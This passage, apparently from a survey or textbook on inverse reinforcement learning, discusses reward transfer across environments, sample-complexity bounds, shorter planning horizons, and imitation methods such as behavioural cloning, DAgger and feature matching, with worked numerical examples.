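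Another approach is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, so the learner can work out the difference in value between the buttons from how often the demonstrator presses each. Let x be the reward for pressing A minus that for pressing B, and let y be the reward in the workshop minus that in the cellar. Demonstrations in the original building give x + 0.9y, and those in the building with swapped lifts give x − 0.9y. The two values together determine x and y exactly, which neither does alone.

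The two environments must differ enough, though. Suppose that in the second building, lift A still goes to the workshop, but lift B also goes there 1 per cent of the time. The second result is then x + 0.891y, which differs from the first by only 0.009y. If the learner knows each result to within 0.01, its estimate of y can be off by 2.2, so it may not know which room is better. With the swapped lifts, results of the same accuracy would determine y to within about 0.01.

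Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem affects earlier results, which required only that the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. In their two-state example, the environments meet this condition, and both demonstrators are nearly optimal under the learned reward. But the learned reward is the negative of the true one, and it causes a loss of about 4.8 in a third environment.

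They measure how different two environments are by an angle θ. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour there, and θ is small if some change other than a constant goes almost unnoticed in both. If each demonstrator's loss under the learned reward is at most α, then the policy loss in any new environment is at most

α / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ depend on the task and on how randomly the demonstrators act. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the bound 66 times looser.

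The constants are a bigger problem, because the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon for the usual model of a randomising demonstrator. With two actions, γ = 0.9, and rewards and randomness both on a scale of 1, the exponential factors alone come to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. In their experiments, two demonstrators crossed a grid with winds from different directions. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a third wind direction.

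They also prove a weaker result for a single demonstrator. The loss in a new environment is bounded by the larger of two terms, one for the error in fitting the demonstrations and one for how far the new environment is from the old one. More data reduces only the first term.

Villin and colleagues extend this work to a learner that can choose where to request each demonstration. The learner first tries every available environment, then requests each later demonstration in the one that would reveal most about the least certain parts of the reward. For the available environments, the bound on policy loss shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on their number. For any other environment, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. Only adding different environments can reduce that term.

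Choosing demonstration environments well can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In the maze experiments, a version of the method without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through all the mazes reached with 100. In the randomly generated tasks with unevenly varied transitions, its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 after 100 demonstrations, compared with 0.196 for cycling.

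## How much data is needed?

Suppose we can tolerate a policy loss of η. By the 2Hε bound, the loss can't exceed η if every reward estimate is within η/(2H) of the truth. A sample-complexity bound then gives a number of observations that guarantees this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

Metelli and colleagues derive such a bound for a learner with simulator access, which can choose any state, action and time step and observe a next state and the demonstrator's action. Their algorithm samples every combination equally often until its confidence intervals are narrow enough. With S states and A actions, it brings the estimated feasible reward set within ε of the true one after a number of samples of order

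H³SA × (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in every environment. The only earlier lower bound they know of, by Komanduru and Honorio in 2021, was of order S log S trajectories for picking one reward out of a finite set.

Two of the three powers of H arise because a transition error of τ can shift an inferred reward by about Hτ, so the transition probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H. Error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about H²/ε² samples per combination. The third power arises because the transitions may differ between time steps, so each step needs its own samples. If the transitions never change, the learner can pool samples across steps, and the number it needs grows with H² instead of H³.

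Substituting ε = η/(2H) gives

4H⁵SA × (log(1/δ) + S) / η².

Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the data needed by 32 if the tolerated total loss η stays the same. If we instead tolerate the same loss per step, η also doubles and the data needed grows by a factor of 8. If the transitions don't change from step to step, these factors are 16 and 4.

### The environments behind the lower bound

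The proof uses two kinds of environment. One is a larger version of the earlier example in which an action led to the bad state with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5. Every action leads to a permanently good or permanently bad state with equal probability, except that one action, in one state at one time step, may have slightly different odds. Whether such an action exists affects which rewards are feasible, so the learner has to look for it. After a million samples, a difference of 0.001 in probability is only two standard errors. The learner has to collect that many samples for every combination of state, action and time step, because any of them could be the unusual one.

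The extra factor of S comes from the other kind of environment, where each action can lead to many different states. The demonstrator's action makes these states equally likely, while every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the rest slightly less. The number of possible patterns of more and less likely states grows exponentially with S. The learner has to work out most of the pattern, because the true reward might favour any half of the states. Fano's inequality limits how reliably a learner can pick the right hypothesis out of many. It implies that the samples needed grow with the logarithm of the number of patterns, and so in proportion to S.

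### One case in numbers

Take H = 50, S = 100, A = 4 and η = 5, which is a tenth of the largest possible return when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Every reward must then be accurate to 0.05. The leading factor in the published upper bound is

8H³SA/ε² = 8 × 125,000 × 400 / 0.0025 = 1.6 × 10¹¹.

That is 8 million samples for each of the 20,000 combinations of state, action and time step, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ in total. The remaining factor, which contains S and the logarithms, is about 3,850 for δ = 0.05 and raises the total to 6 × 10¹⁴. A simulator producing a million samples per second would take 44 hours to generate the smaller total and about 20 years to generate the larger one.

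The part of the lower bound with the factor of S doesn't apply in this case, since its proof requires ε ≤ 1/64 and a horizon of at least 131. The proof of the other part gives a lower bound of about 77 million samples, which is 8 million times smaller than the upper bound. The two bounds grow at the same rate with H, S, A and ε, but they are too far apart to help decide how many samples to collect. They also describe the worst case, in which an action can lead to any of the 100 states, while in most real tasks it can lead to only a few.

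### Does policy loss need this much data?

A lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn an accurate reward isn't a lower bound on the number needed for a low policy loss. In the first kind of environment, the error is at one state and one time step, which an agent visits at most once per episode. An error of ε there adds at most 2ε to the policy loss, so the example doesn't show that keeping the loss to η requires H⁵ samples. Metelli and colleagues left the lower bound for policy loss to future work.

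If the learner only has to return one reward for use in the original environment, it may need very little data. In the numerical case, if the demonstrator is optimal and never randomises, 5,000 queries, one for each state and time step, reveal its whole policy. The earlier reward, which only encourages copying the demonstrator, then leads to no loss and requires no transition samples. The other hundred billion samples are used to learn the whole feasible set, which matters when the reward has to work in a different environment.

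Several later papers also prove lower bounds, but not for policy loss. Zhao and colleagues bound the data needed for accurate values, and Lazzati and colleagues bound the data needed to judge whether a given reward fits the demonstrations. Neither bound applies to policy loss. Potential shaping shows that a learned reward can have wrong values and still lead to the best policy. A reward can also fit the demonstrations without leading to a good policy, since a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations.

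### Exploring without a simulator

A robot usually can't request a sample from an arbitrary state, because it has to get there first. Lindner and colleagues designed the AceIRL algorithm for this situation. It estimates how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and time step, and treats this uncertainty as a reward to collect. A simple greedy version explores with the policy that would collect the most uncertainty under the current transition estimates. It stops when no policy can collect more than a quarter of the tolerated loss.

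The full version also predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce the uncertainty, so that it doesn't send the whole batch to the same place. It excludes policies that are clearly worse than the best one under the current learned reward, since errors that affect only those policies won't matter.

Both versions need at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples when rewards are at most 1, where ε is now the policy loss. Lindner and colleagues obtain the same order for uniform sampling with a simulator. The full version also has a second bound, which is lower when the best action in each state is clearly better than the alternatives.

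The simulations measured how many samples each method needed to bring the policy loss below 40 per cent of the difference between the best and the worst policy. The table gives averages over 50 runs, with the exploration policy updated every 50 episodes.

| Method | Four paths | Double chain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with a simulator | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| AceIRL, full | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| AceIRL, greedy | 24,180 | 16,240 |
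| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |

The simulator reduced the number of samples needed nearly sixfold, even though the worst-case bounds are the same with and without it. The greedy version did worse than random exploration on the four paths. With 200 episodes between updates, the full version needed 16,160 and 20,400 samples, so it lost most of its advantage. In three smaller tasks, the exploration method made little difference.

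The H⁵SA bound lacks the extra factor of S because it applies to only one fixed set of state values. The learner then needs to know only the average value that an action leads to, and the error in that average doesn't grow with the number of states. A guarantee for every feasible reward at once must also hold for the state values that make errors in the estimated probabilities matter most. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the requirement for AceIRL on this basis and got about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²A/ε² transitions. They also object that Lindner and colleagues' accuracy measure doesn't properly account for the estimated transition probabilities, and they construct pairs of problems that are identical by that measure but a distance of 1 apart in values.

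### Fixed datasets

The pessimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs a fixed dataset of about H⁴S²C/ε² episodes, where C is an average coverage coefficient for a reference policy and ε is the error in that policy's values. If the reference policy is optimal and the learner optimises its reward perfectly, the policy loss is at most ε by the earlier guarantee for pessimism, so ε can be set to the tolerated loss without dividing it by 2H.

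The best case is a dataset of the demonstrator's own trajectories. If all the candidate rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the leading term falls to H³S²/ε². For H = 50, S = 100, A = 4 and a loss of 5, the full bound is about 3 × 10⁸ episodes, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is well below the simulator figure because the values only have to be accurate along the demonstrator's path.

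For a learner that can explore, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes to get accurate values under every policy, but only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻³¹ in this case. Their lower bound is H³SA × min(S, A)/ε². When there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds differ only by a factor of H and logarithms. For fixed datasets, the corresponding gap is a factor of H².

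### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for driving or flying a helicopter. A common remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning is to assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that this assumption doesn't help with estimating the feasible reward set. The learner may still have to query the demonstrator in every state.

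The proof uses a single choice between two actions, where the reward depends only on the action and the second action is worth 0. If the demonstrator takes the first action in every state, that action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator takes the second action in even one state, the two actions must be equally good, so the first is also worth 0. A learner that has seen only the first action, but has skipped at least one state, can't rule out either case.

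They therefore measure the demonstrator's loss under a candidate reward instead of asking only whether the reward is feasible. In the example, if all S states are equally likely and the first action is worth 1, the demonstrator loses only 1/S on average from the single exception. A learner that misses this exception therefore makes a tiny error instead of a complete one.

Their algorithm CATY-IRL estimates this loss from two returns. It averages the candidate reward over the demonstrations to get the demonstrator's return, and uses separate exploration data to estimate the best possible return. Exploration takes about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes in general, which Lazzati and colleagues showed in 2024 is close to the minimum. With linear features it takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states S. For H = 50, A = 4 and d = 20, the linear bound is smaller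 above roughly 500 states, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The same rates hold for an imperfect demonstrator whose true loss lies in a known range. In that case the algorithm measures how far the demonstrator's loss under the candidate reward falls outside that range.

Lazzati and colleagues also give a version for fixed datasets, but only for small state spaces. Its bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the data cover. If that pair appears in one episode out of 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times the product of its other factors.

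### Demonstrations are a separate cost

Most of the samples counted so far are observations of the environment, which a simulator may produce with little effort. Observations of the demonstrator usually take a person's time, but the learner tends to need far fewer of them. The 5,000 queries that reveal a deterministic policy are far fewer than the 1.6 × 10¹¹ transitions, and we don't need more queries to get more accurate rewards.

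The number of queries needed does rise if the demonstrator randomises among equally good actions. Metelli and colleagues prove that it must then grow roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which the demonstrator takes any of these actions. If that probability is 1 per cent, about 1,300 queries per state and time step are enough to see every such action across all states and time steps with 95 per cent probability, or 6.4 million queries in total in the numerical case. Zhao and colleagues describe a less demanding kind of feedback, in which the demonstrator only confirms whether they would ever take an action. Rare actions then cause no extra difficulty.

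A learner that gets whole trajectories instead of making queries can't choose which states it sees. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a bound for this case. If the demonstrator visits S′ different states, each with probability at least p per trajectory, then ln(S′/δ)/p trajectories are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,600 trajectories.

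Testing one given reward takes fewer trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 trajectories of 50 steps are enough to estimate the demonstrator's return under that reward to within 5, with 95 per cent probability, regardless of the number of states. Estimating the best possible return still requires knowledge of the environment.

A reward with few parameters also needs fewer demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a learner that knows the environment. The learner assumes that the reward is linear in d features and that the demonstrator randomises much as a Boltzmann-rational one would. Earlier bounds on the learner's excess loss, which measures how well it fits the demonstrator's behaviour, shrank as 1/√n with n trajectories and grew with the square of the horizon. The new bound shrinks as 1/n, so a hundred times as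 many demonstrations reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

The squared error in the parameters also shrinks as 1/n. In a deterministic environment, if the model is correct and the randomness has scale 1, this error is about d/n for large n. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do much better, even when given rough values of the parameters.

However, the error measure gives little weight to parameters that hardly affect the demonstrator's behaviour, even though they may matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose there are 10 features, with feature vectors of length at most 1, and we want the same reward accuracy of 0.05. About 4,000 demonstrations are enough if every combination of parameters has a weight of at least 1, but the number rises to 400,000 if the smallest weight is 0.01.

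### Errors that remain with unlimited data

More samples of the same kind can't identify the true reward within the feasible set or correct a wrong model of the demonstrator. The 1/n rates of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour hold even when no reward in the assumed class explains the behaviour. In that case, however, the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward, which can be far from the true one, as in the example of the snack and the meal.

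## Does a shorter planning horizon help?

The amount of data needed to learn an accurate reward grows steeply with the horizon, so a learner with few demonstrations might do better with a shorter one. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) propose using a discount factor γ̂ below the true γ both to learn the reward and to optimise it. They still evaluate the resulting policy with the true γ. They call the shorter horizon the effective horizon, but that term also means 1/(1−γ), so "learning horizon" is a clearer name.

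The earlier choice between idling and a goal worth 1 at time 10 shows why a shorter horizon can help. With γ = 0.99, estimating the reward for idling at 0.010 per step was enough to keep the agent from the goal. If the agent plans with γ̂ = 0.95, idling forever appears to be worth 0.010 × 20 = 0.20 and the goal 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the agent goes to the goal and loses nothing. More generally, it chooses correctly whenever the estimated reward per step of idling is below γ̂¹⁰(1−γ̂). This limit is highest, at 0.035, when γ̂ = 0.91.

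### Two opposing terms

Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities and has N state-action pairs from an optimal demonstrator who never randomises. Let R be the largest possible reward, S the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

policy loss ≤ [2R/(1−γ̂)²] × √(ln(S|Π|/2δ) / 2N) + R × [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ̂)].

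The last term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. Lowering the discount factor from γ to γ̂ reduces any policy's return by at most R times the difference between the two effective horizons. This loss falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ.

The other term, the estimation error, grows with γ̂. It is the familiar 2ε/(1−γ̂), where the reward error ε can be as large as R/(1−γ̂) times the square root. The horizon factor 1/(1−γ̂) therefore appears twice, as it did for errors in the transition probabilities.

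To see how the terms combine, let J′ be the return under the true reward but discounted by γ̂, and let b be the cost of short-sightedness. Then

J(π⋆) ≤ J′(π⋆) + b ≤ J′(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ̂) + b ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ̂) + b.

The middle step is the uniform-error bound at γ̂. The last step holds because rewards are never negative, so heavier discounting can't raise a return.

### How many policies can be optimal?

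Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a short horizon to reduced overfitting. With a shorter horizon, fewer policies can be optimal, so the learner has fewer ways to fit a small dataset by accident.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one action in each state gives an immediate reward at least 0.5 higher than any other. Later rewards can add at most γ̂/(1−γ̂), which is less than 0.5 when γ̂ is below one third. The agent then always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal. With a larger γ̂, other actions can be better because they lead to higher rewards later.

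The theorem fixes which action has the highest immediate reward in each state, then counts the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function meeting that condition. When the planning discount factor γ̂ is 0, there is only one such policy. As γ̂ approaches 1, the number can reach at least S(A−1)^(S−1), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For 100 states and 9 actions, that is about 10⁹¹.

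However, the theorem doesn't require a minimum lead for the best immediate action, and without one the number is the same for every γ̂ above zero. Any reward can be converted from one nonzero discount factor, γ₁, to another, γ₂, without changing which policies are optimal. The conversion multiplies all the optimal values by γ₁/γ₂ and shifts the rewards in each state, by the same amount for every action, to produce these new values. The discounted value of each next state stays the same, so actions compare as before. For example, even at γ̂ = 0.5, a meal ten steps away beats a snack one step away if the meal is worth more than 512 snacks. A shorter horizon therefore limits the policies only if something prevents the learned rewards from offsetting the heavier discounting.

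Xu and colleagues adapt the analysis in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which avoids this problem by fixing the reward and letting the transition probabilities vary. The number of possible optimal policies then rises from 1 to at least A^(S−2). Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could also vary, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor.

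### Which discount factor does the bound favour?

The table shows the results of minimising Xu and colleagues' bound with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and the logarithm fixed at 20. The largest possible loss is 100.

| Pairs N | Best γ̂ | Bound at best γ̂ | Bound at γ̂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.874 | 96.0 | 632 |
| 100,000 | 0.960 | 87.5 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.987 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.990 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

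The best learning horizon grows with the square root of N until it reaches the true horizon, at about 1.6 million pairs. The horizon should therefore lengthen as data accumulate, but the bound is too loose to set the value of γ̂. With 10,000 pairs, it guarantees only that the learner loses at most 96 per cent of the largest possible return.

The true loss can be far smaller than the bound. In a task with 100 states, 1,000 randomly drawn pairs have a 99.6 per cent chance of covering every state, in which case they reveal the demonstrator's whole policy, but the bound is still about 99. Holding the logarithm at 20 also keeps the bound low, since with δ = 0.05 it allows for only about 490,000 possible policies. With 10⁹¹ policies, the logarithm is about 217 and the best bound for a million pairs rises to 88.

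The proof of the estimation term also has a gap. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues derive an error threshold that grows with √N, but the theorem contains 1/√N. They argue that larger errors become less likely as N grows, but they derived the threshold for a fixed probability, so this doesn't justify replacing √N with 1/√N. The case for a shorter horizon therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

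### Tests on four tasks

The experiments used grids in which the agent had nine actions and moved at random 10 per cent of the time. Two tasks had a reward of 1 at goal states and 0 elsewhere, one with 4 goals among 100 states and the other with 6 among 225. In the other two, 10 coloured objects on a 100-state grid determined the rewards, through a linear rule in one task and a nonlinear rule in the other. The true discount factor was 0.99, and each task had 10 randomly generated versions.

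Xu and colleagues chose γ̂ by cross-validation:

1. Put 80 per cent of the demonstrated pairs in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99.
3. For each one, learn a reward from the training set and compute its optimal policy.
4. Keep the discount factor whose policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the fewest validation states.

Xu and colleagues tested this with two methods, a linear program based on Ng and Russell's and a maximum-entropy method for which the true horizon was 20 steps. For both methods, the best horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks. When data were limited, the number of wrong actions first fell as the horizon grew and then rose sharply. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation worked almost as well as using an oracle that trained on all the demonstrations and checked every state. They present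 these results as curves, without a table of error counts.

Contrary to the bound, the best discount factor was high with the least data, dropped as data increased, then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that a long horizon helps the learner extend what it knows to neighbouring states, which matters most when it has seen very few states. The bound doesn't include this benefit, so the γ̂ that minimises the bound can only rise with more data. For 100 pairs, that γ̂ is 0, which ignores the future.

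With plentiful data, the linear program made few errors even at very small γ̂. In these tasks the learned reward can serve as the value function. If the learner gives each state a reward equal to its true long-term value, an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the same choices as the demonstrator. The loss that the bound attributes to short-sightedness doesn't appear because the bound assumes that the learned reward stays close to the true one, and a reward equal to long-term value need not.

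The tests have other limitations. They count wrong actions instead of measuring policy loss, so taking a different but equally short route counts as much as a fatal mistake. On average, fewer than two of the 20 candidate discount factors are above 0.9, although that range covers effective horizons from 10 to 100. In the maximum-entropy tests, the experimenters collected new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps fixed. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives 5 random starting points, while a horizon of 5 gives 20. Shorter horizons therefore had more varied data, which may explain part of their advantage.

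### Planning with inaccurate transition probabilities

The evidence is clearer for ordinary planning, where Jiang and colleagues found the same effect ten years earlier. Their bound has the same two terms, but N is the number of observed transitions for each state-action pair, and the estimation error comes from the transition probabilities. Because the reward is known, it can't be adjusted to make up for a short horizon, so planning with a short horizon causes a real loss.

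Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each task they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 steps, and estimated both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The discount factor that gave the lowest policy loss rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. In these tasks, each action leads at random to one of five states, so a choice probably has little influence on rewards many steps later, and ignoring those rewards does little harm to the policy.

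They also tried choosing the discount factor by cross-validation. No fixed discount factor was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed one each time. They warn that a small validation set can give a biased estimate of a policy's value and may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

The effect also appeared when the planner had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In a simulated rock-sampling task, a search algorithm did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state.

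### When shortening the horizon hurts

A shorter horizon is risky when important rewards come late. If the goal in the idling example is 50 steps away, planning with γ = 0.99 gives the right choice as long as the estimated reward for idling is below 0.006. With γ̂ = 0.9, that limit falls to 0.0005. Even the best learning horizon, with γ̂ = 0.98, raises the limit only to 0.007.

When the transition probabilities and rewards are accurate, there is no estimation error for a shorter horizon to reduce. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) bounds the loss in policy quality that a shorter horizon can cause in this case. The bounds use properties of the task, some of which depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions.

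A learned reward that compensates for a short horizon can also fail in a new environment. Suppose the snack and meal are still worth 1 and 3, but the demonstrator is no longer short-sighted. With the true discount factor of 0.98, the demonstrator walks the ten steps to the meal. A learner that uses γ̂ = 0.8 can explain this choice only if the meal is worth at least 7.5. If it infers a value of 8, it also chooses the meal and loses nothing in this environment.

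If the meal is instead 20 steps away, it is still the better choice, with a true value of 2.00 against 0.98 for the snack. But the learner values the meal at 8 × 0.8²⁰ = 0.09 and the snack at 0.8, so it takes the snack and loses 1.02 in true value. Optimising the same learned reward with the true discount factor would fix this mistake but cause others. For example, when the meal is 60 steps away, the snack is slightly better, but the learner would choose the meal.

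Shortening the horizon everywhere may not be necessary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the planning horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the agent's model accumulates around it, so the agent can still plan far ahead where the model is reliable. In the paper's experiments, the method learned policies more efficiently than the baselines, but the errors were in the transition model, not in a reward inferred from demonstrations.

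### Planning a few steps at a time

Receding-horizon methods shorten the horizon mainly to save computation. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state.

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applies this to learning a cost function, a reward with the opposite sign. From each state, the algorithm samples many control sequences of K steps and gives more weight to those with a low learned cost. It adjusts the cost so that the resulting states look more like the next K steps of the demonstrations, then moves forward one step.

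One experiment varied K, the number of steps the learner looks ahead, for a simulated one-legged robot in a task of 1,000 steps. The demonstrator scored 3,222. With K = 5, the learner improved quickly but stalled at about 1,100, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score. With K = 20 it reached 3,072. With K = 100 it reached 3,083, but it needed more than ten times as many simulated steps as with K = 20 to get above 3,000. Looking 20 steps ahead was therefore nearly enough for this task. The experiment didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether a short horizon prevents overfitting.

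Xu, Gao and Hsu also prove that if the planned and demonstrated K-step sequences are close at every step, the difference in how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state grows at most linearly with the length of the task. This difference is measured as a share of time, so the gap in total cost could still grow with the square of the length. They leave open whether a cost learned this way works with a different optimiser.

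## Is copying the demonstrator safer than learning a reward?

A learner that copies the demonstrator has no learned reward to over-optimise, but it makes other mistakes. Most guarantees for copying bound the imitation gap, J(πᴱ) − J(π̂), which is the return of the demonstrator's policy πᴱ minus that of the learned policy π̂. This gap excludes any return the demonstrator loses compared with the best policy.

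### How small mistakes compound

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Suppose the demonstrator never randomises and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone would choose a different action, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's trajectories. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitation gap is at most H²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the horizon H.

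To derive it, let pₕ be the chance of a disagreement at step h, so that these chances add up to Hp. Until its first disagreement, the clone stays in states that the demonstrator would also have reached, so the first disagreement falls on step h with probability at most pₕ. After that, the clone may be in states that no demonstration contains, and it can lose up to 1 on each of the H − h + 1 steps that are left. Hence

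J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ pₕ (H − h + 1) ≤ H × Σ pₕ = H²p.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it takes on a path through a field. It learned by copying a demonstrator who never left the path, so it has no example of how to return. If it takes a wrong step one time in 1,000 and then wanders the field for the remaining steps, it loses 4.9 on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the loss.

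Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. The program is wrong 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous symbol, but it can get 29 of 100 symbols wrong when it must use its own previous output.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the demonstrator what to do in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Now p is the mistake rate in the states the learner itself reaches. If a single wrong action reduces the total reward by at most u when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the imitation gap is at most uHp.

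The proof compares policies that follow the learner for t steps and then the demonstrator. Delaying the switch by one step lowers performance by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, and H such delays turn the demonstrator's policy into the learner's.

In the field, the demonstrator would return to the path one step after a wrong step, so u is 1. A robot that learns to do the same loses 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. If a wrong step takes the robot over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training.

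### When the extra horizon factor disappears

The H²p bound takes the mistake rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra asked in 2024 how the gap depends on the number of demonstrated trajectories, and found that cloning can avoid the second factor of H. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss,

−Σ ln π(aₕ | sₕ),

summed over all demonstrated steps. For one trajectory, this sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone makes every one of the demonstrator's choices. Minimising it therefore limits the chance of any mistake in a whole trajectory.

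A short argument shows the effect for a finite set Π of policies that don't randomise and that include the demonstrator's. Suppose a policy departs from the demonstrator's choices somewhere in a trajectory with probability q. The chance that n demonstrations fail to reveal this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations therefore has q ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n. A trajectory with a mistake costs at most H, so

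J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ H × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the clone makes a mistake in at most 1.7 per cent of trajectories, so over 100 steps its gap is at most 1.7. We then know only that the mistake rate per step is also at most 1.7 per cent, and putting that into H²p gives 168, more than the largest possible return. If the task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, a mistake reduces the return by at most 1, and the new bound doesn't grow with the horizon.

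The loss in the field example was quadratic because the mistake rate per step stayed fixed as trajectories got longer. At that rate, the robot went wrong in about 10 per cent of 100-step trajectories and 18 per cent of 200-step ones. If the number of demonstrated trajectories is fixed, longer ones contain more examples, which can lower the mistake rate per step.

The linear bound holds only if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's, the learner uses one policy for all time steps, and the demonstrator never randomises. If the learner fits a separate policy to each step, ln|Π| becomes H times as large and the second factor of H returns. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that, in the worst case, the number of trajectories needed to bring the gap below g grows as 1/g for a demonstrator who never randomises and as 1/g² for one who does. People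 seldom act the same way every time, so 1/g² is the safer assumption for human data.

### Matching totals instead of actions

Copying doesn't have to mean reproducing each action. Abbeel and Ng describe each state by k features between 0 and 1, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted feature totals under policy π. The return is then w · μ(π), and

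|J(πᴱ) − J(π̂)| = |w · (μ(πᴱ) − μ(π̂))| ≤ ‖μ(πᴱ) − μ(π̂)‖.

The right-hand side doesn't contain w. A policy that nearly matches the demonstrator's totals therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class, and the learner never has to find out which one is true. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches such a policy by trying out rewards:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
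2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
3. Stop when the margin is small enough, and mix the policies so that their average totals come as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

This procedure would correct the overestimate in the two-region example. A policy that favoured the rare region would visit it far more often than the demonstrator did, so the next set of weights would penalise that region. To make such corrections, the learner has to run or simulate its policies, which cloning doesn't require.

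For an imitation gap of at most g, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k/(g(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. For 100 features, γ = 0.99, g = 5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 660,000. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, need only about 60,000 in the same case, if there are no other errors. Because the weights add up to at most 1, an error of x in every feature total changes the return by at most x. The learner can therefore estimate each total separately, and k enters only through the logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe that this improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

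If even the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by up to ε in some state, the loss bound gains a term of 2ε/(1−γ), the same as for optimising a learned reward. Matching the demonstrator's feature totals removes the need to pick the right reward from the class of weighted sums, but that class must still contain a good approximation to the true reward.

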